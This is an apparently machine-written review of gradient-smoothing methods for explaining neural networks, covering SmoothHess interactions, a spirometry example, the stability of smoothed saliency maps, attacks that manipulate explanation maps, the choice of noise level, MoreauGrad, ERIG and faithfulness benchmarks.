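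Smoothing is optional in this test, because the softmax function is curved and gives a class probability a non-zero Hessian even in a ReLU network. Torop and colleagues also tested this unsmoothed Hessian. It matched the best result at the smallest MNIST step but was much weaker on CIFAR10, where 32.5% of predictions did not change after a step of length 0.4.

The best amount of smoothing depended on both the test and the network. For a distance of 0.25 on MNIST, the softplus pair did best with β = 8 in the attacks and β = 400 for the PMSE of the class score. A softplus copy that predicts average behaviour well may therefore be poor at identifying the directions in which the network is most sensitive.

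### Interactions between parts of a picture

Torop and colleagues also mapped the interactions for three CIFAR10 images. They divided each image into 20 to 25 regions and, for each pair of regions, added up the interactions between pixels in one and pixels in the other. They then chose one region and coloured the others by their interaction with it.

In each image, the chosen region had a strong positive interaction with a nearby part of the same object. A car's side mirror interacted with its front wheel, the tip of a frog's head with the side of its head, and the upper part of a dog's front leg with the lower part.

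These pairs are plausible, but they don't show that the network recognises objects by their parts. Neighbouring regions may interact strongly in a convolutional network whatever they contain, because its early layers combine nearby pixels. Comparing pairs of regions on the object with pairs of background regions the same distance apart could test this. Torop and colleagues acknowledged that judging such maps is subjective, so they also reported the PMSE for each map. At radius 0.25, SmoothHess had by far the lowest error on all three images.

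### Lung-function curves

The medical example concerns spirometry, a breathing test in which a patient blows into a device that records the exhaled volume over time. Doctors use it to diagnose lung diseases such as chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. One of the test's main measurements is FEV1, the largest volume a person can breathe out in one second.

Torop and colleagues trained a convolutional network to predict each participant's FEV1 from breaths interrupted by coughs, which clinics usually discard. They took 8,721 curves of such breaths from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and used 80% of them for training. The target was the participant's best measurement from the same visit. Each curve covered 15 seconds in steps of 0.05 seconds, which gave 300 input features.

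They then examined two curves. They grouped the features into half-second intervals and used SmoothHess to measure how each interval interacted with the first.

In the first curve, the patient coughed within four seconds, and the volume stopped rising for a while. The strongest interactions with the first interval occurred at this plateau, and SmoothGrad gave the first interval relatively little importance. The second curve had no detectable cough in the first four seconds. Its first interval was important, and its interactions were weaker and peaked later, near small fluctuations in the curve.

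Torop and colleagues argue that any network trained to predict FEV1 should use cough plateaus as an important signal, since coughing strongly affects the measurement. A cough makes the early part of a curve a less reliable guide to lung function, so it would be sensible for the network to use an interaction, giving that part less weight when it detects a plateau.

However, the evidence consists of two curves interpreted by eye. The interpretation is also flexible, because one can link the strongest interactions to a cough in one curve and to small fluctuations in the other. The roughly 1,700 test curves would have allowed a systematic check, such as locating the cough plateaus automatically and comparing the interactions there with those at the same times in curves without an early cough.

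The network's inaccuracy also limits the medical conclusions. Its mean-squared error on the test curves was 0.547. If FEV1 was measured in litres, the typical error was about 0.74 litres, which is large because adult FEV1 is usually only a few litres. SmoothHess can correctly describe an inaccurate network, but the interactions it finds may then have little to do with the lungs.

Torop and colleagues also applied SmoothHess to the first curve with two networks that had different kernel widths. The kernel width is the length of the short stretch of input that a convolutional layer uses to compute each output. The interactions were mostly between nearby times with the narrower kernel, but extended across much longer intervals with the wider one.

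This result arises because two features can interact only if some part of the network combines them before a non-linear step. If early and late parts of the curve go through separate units and the network only adds their outputs at the end, the mixed derivative is zero. A narrow kernel keeps distant times separate for more layers, which leaves fewer layers where they can interact. The main network's kernel was 200 steps (10 seconds) wide, so even its first layer combined distant parts of the curve.

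The kernel comparison is more persuasive than the cough plateaus because the architecture gives a reason to expect the result in advance. But it involves one curve and two networks. Training the same design several times would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

### Replication and later use

No one appears to have independently replicated these measurements or published a test of SmoothHess on a transformer or a language model. Torop and colleagues released their code, and the three image datasets are public, so repeating the PMSE measurements should be fairly easy. A repeat could also settle the question about the raw gradient.

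Later work on interactions has mostly obtained second derivatives in other ways. Najafi and colleagues come closest to adopting SmoothHess, although their experiments use softplus. They propose SmoothHess as a "pluggable" component of Feature-Function Curvature Analysis, their method for describing each feature's role in a network. They consider SmoothHess's adjustable covariance useful for highly targeted analysis.

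The main test used artificial loan data in which two particular features interacted, and a network trained on these data explained 99% of the variance in the target. The softplus Hessian showed a strong interaction for that pair only. SmoothHess may therefore add little over the softplus Hessian when the data have few features and the interaction is strong.

Using SmoothHess in their method would also introduce a bias, because their interaction score averages absolute mixed derivatives. If the true derivative is zero but each estimate has normally distributed sampling error with standard deviation s, the average absolute value is about 0.8s. Averaging over more data points doesn't remove this bias. Reducing it would require more noise samples per data point or a correction for the expected error.

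For large images, *H-Sets* computes Hessians of ImageNet classifiers by smoothing the internal units. According to the paper, extending the method to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches (tokens), is non-trivial.

Language models represent each token, a word or part of a word, by a list of numbers called an embedding. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) measures interactions with the ordinary Hessian and with a variant, Hessian × Input, that also multiplies by the input embeddings.

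Applying SmoothHess to a language model would mean adding noise to the embeddings. The noisy embeddings would generally not correspond to any token, so the network would receive inputs that never occur in normal use. Memory use would also grow quickly. A sentence of 20 tokens with 768 numbers each has 15,360 input features, and its Hessian takes about 0.9 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Summing the entries for each pair of tokens would reduce the Hessian to a 20 × 20 table, but positive and negative entries could cancel.

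## Stability and faithfulness of smoothed explanations

An explanation is stable if it barely changes when something unimportant changes, such as the random sample of training data or noise too faint to see in the image. It is faithful if it correctly describes the network. A stable explanation can still be unfaithful. For example, a map that is the same for every image and every network would be perfectly stable without explaining anything.

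### Whether the gradient of h explains f

The main objection to smoothed explanations is that they describe the wrong function. The network predicts with f, but SmoothGrad returns the gradient of the smoothed function h. Even Wang and colleagues, who recommend smoothing, treat SmoothGrad as the ordinary gradient map of a different model.

The usual reply is that h depends only on f and Σ, so its gradient measures a definite property of f, namely how the network's average output changes when the whole Gaussian distribution of inputs shifts. The raw gradient measures how f changes over steps too small to switch any unit on or off. The better choice depends on the size of the steps the user cares about.

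The function f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(50x) is a straight line plus a small, rapid oscillation. Its slope at x = 0 is 6. Smoothing with σ = 0.1 averages out the oscillation, so the slope of the smoothed function h is 1.00. The table compares the true change in f with the linear estimate from each slope.

| Step from x = 0 | True change in f | Predicted by raw slope | Predicted by smoothed slope |
|---|---|---|---|
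| 0.01 | 0.058 | 0.060 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.600 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.974 | 6.000 | 1.000 |

The raw slope is accurate for the smallest step and the smoothed slope for the largest. At a step of 0.1, close to the ripple's wavelength, both are poor, but the raw slope's error is six times that of the smoothed slope.

Some researchers measure faithfulness by closeness to the raw gradient. By that standard, the smoothed slope is off by 5 and the raw slope has no error by definition. This standard suits someone looking for the cause of one misclassification, because the ripple itself may have tipped the decision and smoothing would hide it. It is a poor fit for studying how the output responds to visible changes in a picture. The perturbation error (PMSE) that Torop and colleagues used avoids this dispute by comparing predictions with f itself at a chosen distance.

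The reply works only if the user knows Σ and cares about the inputs that the smoothing averages over. It is weaker for softplus copies of the network, which don't depend on f alone.

### Retraining the network

Two networks trained on the same task with different data samples can have very different gradient maps. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, studied whether smoothing makes the maps more similar.

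Their theory considers two training sets of n examples that differ in a single example. The stability error is the largest effect that this swap can have on a map's expected distance from the average map over all possible training sets. They assume that training takes T steps of stochastic gradient descent, with a step size of at most c/t at step t. Let b limit how fast the gradient of the training loss changes with the weights. For raw gradients, their upper bound on the stability error is proportional to

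T^(bc/(bc+1))/(n − 1),

if the other constants stay fixed. It therefore falls with more data and rises with longer training. For SmoothGrad, they multiply the raw-gradient bound by

(K/σ)^(1/(bc+1)),

where K depends on the sizes of the weight matrices.

The paper's introduction describes this as an improvement by a factor of 1/σ, but the theorem gives a weaker effect unless bc is close to zero. Doubling σ divides the bound by 1.41 if bc = 1, but by only 1.07 if bc = 9. The SmoothGrad bound is lower than the raw-gradient bound only when σ exceeds K, which is 0.25 for five layers whose weight matrices all have norm 1. Because these are upper bounds, a lower one doesn't prove that the error is lower.

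Ye and Farnia define the fidelity error as the distance between the smoothed and raw maps, and for SmoothGrad they bound it above by Λσ√d, where Λ again depends on the weights. A bound of this form can't hold for ReLU networks, because just to the right of a ReLU's kink the raw slope is 1 and the smoothed slope is about 0.5, however small σ is. For inputs spread evenly around the kink, however, the average gap between the two slopes is proportional to σ. The bound also doesn't imply that the error grows with σ, since a linear network has zero error at every σ.

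The experiments used ResNet34 on CIFAR10 and ResNet50 on ImageNet. Retraining a network for every possible swap would take too much computation, so Ye and Farnia split the training data into two disjoint halves and trained one network on each. For ImageNet, each half had 500,000 images. As σ rose, the average distance between the two networks' maps fell on both datasets, and the distance between smoothed and raw maps rose.

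The falling distance is weaker evidence than it seems, because averaging gradients that point in different directions shrinks the values in a map, and two maps with smaller values are closer together even if their patterns agree no better. The overlap between the 500 highest-ranked pixels doesn't depend on the maps' scale. The next table gives this overlap (shared pixels divided by all pixels in either set) and structural similarity, a standard measure of how alike two images look. All smoothed maps used 100 samples with σ at 15% of the pixel range. Swin-T is a vision transformer, and ConvNeXt-T is a recent convolutional network.

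| ImageNet classifiers compared | Similarity, raw | Similarity, smoothed | Overlap, raw | Overlap, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, different training images | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| ResNet50, different training recipes | 0.150 | 0.179 | 0.050 | 0.092 |
| ResNet34 and ResNet50 | 0.141 | 0.180 | 0.053 | 0.112 |
| ResNet50 and Swin-T | 0.095 | 0.140 | 0.025 | 0.068 |
| ResNet50 and ConvNeXt-T | 0.102 | 0.167 | 0.035 | 0.079 |
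| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.047 | 0.100 |

Smoothing roughly doubled the overlap in most rows, so the improvement isn't just an effect of scale. The two networks trained on different images shared about 57 of their top 500 pixels before smoothing and about 109 after, compared with about 5 expected by chance in a 224 × 224 image. Nearly four fifths of the top pixels still differed after smoothing.

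Smoothing sometimes made maps less similar. It lowered the structural similarity between the Integrated Gradients maps for Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T from 0.268 to 0.242. For the networks trained on different images, it also lowered the similarity of maps from Grad-CAM, which produces coarse, block-like maps, from 0.872 to 0.846. When Ye and Farnia varied σ, agreement was highest at a particular value, so adding more noise does not always improve it.

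These results suggest that networks trained on similar data share more of their coarse behaviour than of their fine detail. The results support smoothing for users who want to learn about the data or a type of network. But a user debugging one network may need the fine detail that a similarly trained network lacks. Ye and Farnia draw the same distinction, recommending stability for discovering patterns and fidelity for tracing misclassifications.

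A method could also produce similar maps for different networks because its output does not depend on the network. Earlier sanity checks by Adebayo and colleagues tested whether maps depend on what a network has learned. Ye and Farnia note that SmoothGrad passed these checks, but they leave the effect of σ on them to future work.

### Manipulated images

An attacker can also change the explanation without changing the network. Dombrowski and colleagues searched for a small change v to an image x that minimises

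‖e(x + v) − e*‖² + γ‖p(x + v) − p(x)‖².

Here e(x) is the explanation map, e* is a target map chosen by the attacker, p(x) is the vector of network outputs, and γ sets the relative weight of the two terms. The first term pulls the map towards the target, and the second keeps the outputs nearly constant. The target was the map of another image, so a picture of a dog could receive the explanation map of a picture of a cat.

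One attack was tested against six explanation methods on VGG-16, using 100 ImageNet images per method. The manipulated explanation maps closely resembled their targets, while the changes to the images were hardly visible. Every image kept its predicted class, and the median change in the network's outputs was about 0.001.

Dombrowski and colleagues explain this result geometrically. The inputs that give the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a small movement along it can greatly change the gradient's direction. For a softplus network, they prove that this direction changes by at most βC times the distance along the surface, where C depends on the weights, provided the gradient doesn't become too small. A smaller β therefore limits the attack, but the distance along a curved surface can be much longer than the straight line between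 the two images.

They tested smoothing against two attacks. The first attack targeted the unsmoothed map, and the user then smoothed the explanation of the manipulated image. Lowering β restored the original map, and so did raising σ in SmoothGrad with ten noisy copies per map. In the second attack, the attacker knew about the smoothing and targeted the smoothed map directly, but this still worked less well than attacking unsmoothed maps. SmoothGrad and softplus with β = 0.8 resisted the second attack about equally well, but softplus took much less computation.

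Wang and colleagues attacked SmoothGrad on ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They changed each pixel value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, and multiplied each gradient by the input to form the map. SmoothGrad used 50 samples, with noise at 10% of the pixel range for CIFAR-10 and 20% for ImageNet.

The table shows their results for the type of attack that Dombrowski and colleagues devised. Each entry is the area under a curve across the four attack sizes, so a rank correlation of 1 at every size would give 3.

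| Measure | CIFAR-10, raw | CIFAR-10, SmoothGrad | ImageNet, raw | ImageNet, SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight left on the original top pixels (higher is better) | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 1.45 |
| Rank correlation with the original map (higher is better) | 1.82 | 1.70 | 1.73 | 2.10 |
| Cosine distance from the original map (lower is better) | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.47 |

On ImageNet, SmoothGrad halved the cosine distance and did better on the other two measures. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the distance by only 18%, and its rank correlation was slightly worse than the raw gradient's. The higher noise level on ImageNet may explain part of the difference. In a separate test on 200 ImageNet images, perturbations aimed at the raw gradient changed Integrated Gradients maps more than SmoothGrad maps.

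The mathematical guarantee for h is too weak to explain this resistance. A change of length r in the input moves the gradient of h by at most 0.80Lr/σ, where L is the Lipschitz constant of f. But two gradients of h cannot differ by more than 2L, so the bound is useful only when r is below 2.5σ. With σ = 0.2 and pixels scaled from 0 to 1, that limit is 0.5, whereas a change of 8 out of 255 in every value of a 224 × 224 colour image has length 12. The evidence for resistance therefore comes only from the particular attacks tested, and a stronger attack might do better. Wang and colleagues ran their attacks for 50 iterations, while Dombrowski and colleagues used 1,500 against SmoothGrad.

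Another defence is to train a smoother network. Wang and colleagues added a penalty on the largest eigenvalue of an approximate Hessian of the training loss. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the cosine distance for the raw gradient from 0.72 to 0.41, which is better than SmoothGrad's 0.59 on the ordinary network. Because the raw gradient describes the network that makes the predictions, this method also avoids the objection that it explains a different function. However, it requires retraining, so it doesn't help explain a network that is already in use.

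The manipulated raw map correctly gives the slope of f at the manipulated image, but the attack shows that this slope can reveal very little about f even a short distance away. This supports smoothing for users who want nearly identical images to have nearly identical explanations.

### Changing σ

A smoothed map can also change with σ, even for the same image and network. Mehrpanah and colleagues give examples for ResNet-50 on ImageNet in which different noise levels produced clearly different maps of the same prediction.

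They argue that maps made with different amounts of noise can contradict each other about which pixel matters more. Suppose two pixels contribute equally to the output overall, but the output varies slowly with the first and rapidly with the second. With little noise, the second pixel ranks higher because rapid variation produces steep slopes. With more noise, those slopes cancel out and the first pixel ranks higher.

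Their proof concerns averages of squared gradients and relies on a formula that fails for a simple sine wave, but the argument holds for ordinary SmoothGrad. For f = sin(x₁) + ½ sin(4x₂), the gradient of h at the origin is

(exp(−σ²/2), 2exp(−8σ²)).

The amount of smoothing can change which input ranks first. For f(x₁, x₂) = sin(x₁) + ½ sin(4x₂), the smoothed gradient at the origin is (0.995, 1.846) at σ = 0.1, so x₂ ranks first. At σ = 0.5 it is (0.882, 0.271), so x₁ ranks first. The order switches at σ ≈ 0.30. Smoothing can also change the sign of an effect. For f(x) = sin(x) − ½ sin(4x), the slope at zero is −1 without smoothing and +0.61 with σ = 0.5.

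Squared gradients can reverse the order of x₁ and x₂ for some functions, though they don't in the first example. For f = ½x₂ + max(0, x₁ − 1) at the origin, the average squared slope for x₂ is 0.25 at every σ. For x₁ it rises from 0.02 at σ = 0.5 to 0.42 at σ = 5, because more of the noisy inputs activate the unit. Mehrpanah and colleagues' conclusion is therefore correct, although their proof doesn't establish it.

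Maps made with different values of σ can all be correct, because each describes the network's behavior over a Gaussian cloud of inputs of a different size. They contradict each other only if the user reads each one as a complete ranking of the pixels. A map is therefore hard to interpret without its σ, and a user who tries several values and keeps the most appealing map may just be confirming an expectation.

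Mehrpanah and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is their rule for choosing a single σ, which has the problems discussed earlier. The second, SpectralLens, averages squared gradients over many values of σ, spread evenly between 0 and 1 in their experiments. In their deletion test on ImageNet, SpectralLens did worse than squared gradients at the usual 10% noise, scoring 0.169 compared with 0.157 (lower is better).

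Averaging over σ still requires the user to choose a range. In the first sine example, averaging the signed gradients over σ from 0 to 1 gives (0.86, 0.63) and ranks x₁ first, while averaging from 0 to 0.5 gives (0.96, 1.20) and ranks x₂ first. A companion method, ArgLens, keeps more information by recording the σ at which each pixel's average squared gradient is largest. Showing maps at two or three stated noise levels would serve a similar purpose. Both approaches require gradients at several noise levels, which Mehrpanah and colleagues acknowledge takes a lot of computation.

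### MoreauGrad

Averaging is not the only way to smooth f. In 2023 Zhang and Farnia proposed MoreauGrad, which Ye and Farnia describe as a robust and sparsified version of the raw-gradient and SmoothGrad methods. It takes its name from the Moreau envelope,

M(x) = min over z of [f(z) + ‖z − x‖²/(2ρ)].

For each input x, the envelope is the minimum over points z of f(z) plus a penalty for the distance between x and z. The parameter ρ plays the role of σ, since a larger value allows z to be farther from x.

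If a single point z* achieves the minimum, the gradient of the envelope M is (x − z*)/ρ, which equals ∇f(z*) if f is differentiable at z*. The envelope's gradient is then the raw gradient at one selected neighbour, whereas SmoothGrad averages raw gradients over many random neighbours. Finding z* requires an optimisation for each image but no random noise.

For a single ReLU, the envelope is 0 for u below 0, u²/(2ρ) between 0 and ρ, and u − ρ/2 above ρ. Its slope rises linearly from 0 at the kink to 1 at u = ρ, whereas the Gaussian-smoothed slope is 0.5 at the kink because the Gaussian is symmetric. The envelope's second derivative jumps at 0 and at ρ, so the envelope is less suitable for measuring interactions.

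The envelope smooths kinks that bend upwards but can leave downward ones unchanged. For f(u) = −|u|, the envelope is −|u| − ρ/2, which has the same kink. ReLU networks contain both kinds because a unit's outgoing weights can be positive or negative. Smoothing f with a Gaussian before taking the envelope solves this problem. The second derivatives of the smoothed function h are never below −0.80L/σ, so its envelope has a continuous gradient as long as ρ is less than 1.25σ/L. The objection that the explanation describes a different function also applies to the envelope, and the user has to report ρ instead of σ.

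### Stability theory for ReLU networks

Gaussian smoothing can also serve purely as a tool in a proof. Myana and colleagues use it this way for Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients, or ERIG. Like Integrated Gradients, ERIG follows a straight path from a black image to the input. At each step along the path the output changes by some amount, and ERIG divides this amount among the pixels with the weights

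wᵢ = exp(gᵢ²/τ)/Σⱼ exp(gⱼ²/τ),

where gᵢ is the gradient for pixel i. A small τ gives most of the change to the pixels with the steepest gradients, while a large τ spreads it almost evenly.

Suppose the input changes by a small vector η. Myana and colleagues prove that, apart from terms of order ‖η‖², the map changes by at most

(L + ½MD)‖η‖ + L²MD‖η‖/(2τ).

Here D is the length of the path and M limits how fast the gradient of f can change. Raising τ shrinks the second term, which comes from changes in the weights.

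A ReLU network has no finite M, because its gradient jumps. Myana and colleagues therefore apply the theorem to h, for which M is at most proportional to L/σ. They point out that this works for every σ above zero, so h can be arbitrarily close to f. But the bound grows without limit as σ shrinks, which weakens the guarantee. The theorem applies to ERIG maps of h, whereas the experiments computed ERIG maps of f. The evidence for stability in ReLU networks is therefore mainly experimental. The measured gains were as large on the ReLU-based networks as on the smooth ones.

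Those experiments also show how much the choice of measure matters. Myana and colleagues added 50 random perturbations to each of 100 ImageNet images and recorded the largest change in each map. On ResNet101, the largest change averaged 0.000086 for ERIG, 0.139 for SmoothGrad and 0.687 for Integrated Gradients. But ERIG's weights add up to 1 over all the pixels, so its individual values are tiny and its absolute changes are bound to be small.

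A relative measure, which accounts for the size of the map and of the image, gave 1.07 for ERIG, 102 for SmoothGrad and 30 for Integrated Gradients. ERIG was still the most stable, but SmoothGrad, which had been five times more stable than Integrated Gradients on the absolute measure, was three times less stable on the relative one. SmoothGrad was more stable than Integrated Gradients on all six networks by the absolute measure and on four of them by the relative measure.

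ERIG also illustrates why stability isn't enough. As τ grows very large, every pixel receives the same share, so the map becomes extremely stable but doesn't show which pixels matter. Myana and colleagues found that faithfulness and localisation scores peaked at an intermediate τ of around 3.

### Benchmarks of faithfulness

Many benchmarks test a map by adding or removing pixels in the order the map ranks them and recording the network's confidence. In the 2026 comparison by Myana and colleagues, SmoothGrad had the lowest insertion score on all six networks. On ResNet101 it scored 0.18, compared with 0.40 for Integrated Gradients and 0.49 for ERIG. In the deletion test it ranked last or second to last on every network.

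The comparison didn't include the raw gradient, so these scores don't show that smoothing made the gradient less faithful. Every other method followed a path from an uninformative image to the input. Path methods take into account large changes, such as adding or removing a pixel, while SmoothGrad measures the response to small changes to the image.

The ranking also depends on how researchers run the test. In the deletion test by Mehrpanah and colleagues on ImageNet, where lower scores are better, SmoothGrad scored 0.179 and the standard version of Integrated Gradients, which multiplies by the input, scored 0.204. Myana and colleagues, however, found Integrated Gradients better than SmoothGrad on all six networks.

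SmoothGrad did much better when Myana and colleagues compared the highlighted pixels with outlines of the object. Its overlap with the outlined region was the second highest, behind ERIG, on five of the six networks. But a network may rely on the background, and a faithful map would then highlight pixels outside the object. A high score therefore shows that a map matches what people expect, but it is weaker evidence that the map describes the network.

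Torop and colleagues compared SmoothGrad with the raw gradient by using each to attack CIFAR10 classifiers. A step of length 0.4 against the smoothed gradient changed more predictions than an equal step against the raw gradient. These were the predictions of the original network f, so at that distance the gradient of the smoothed function h was the better guide to f.
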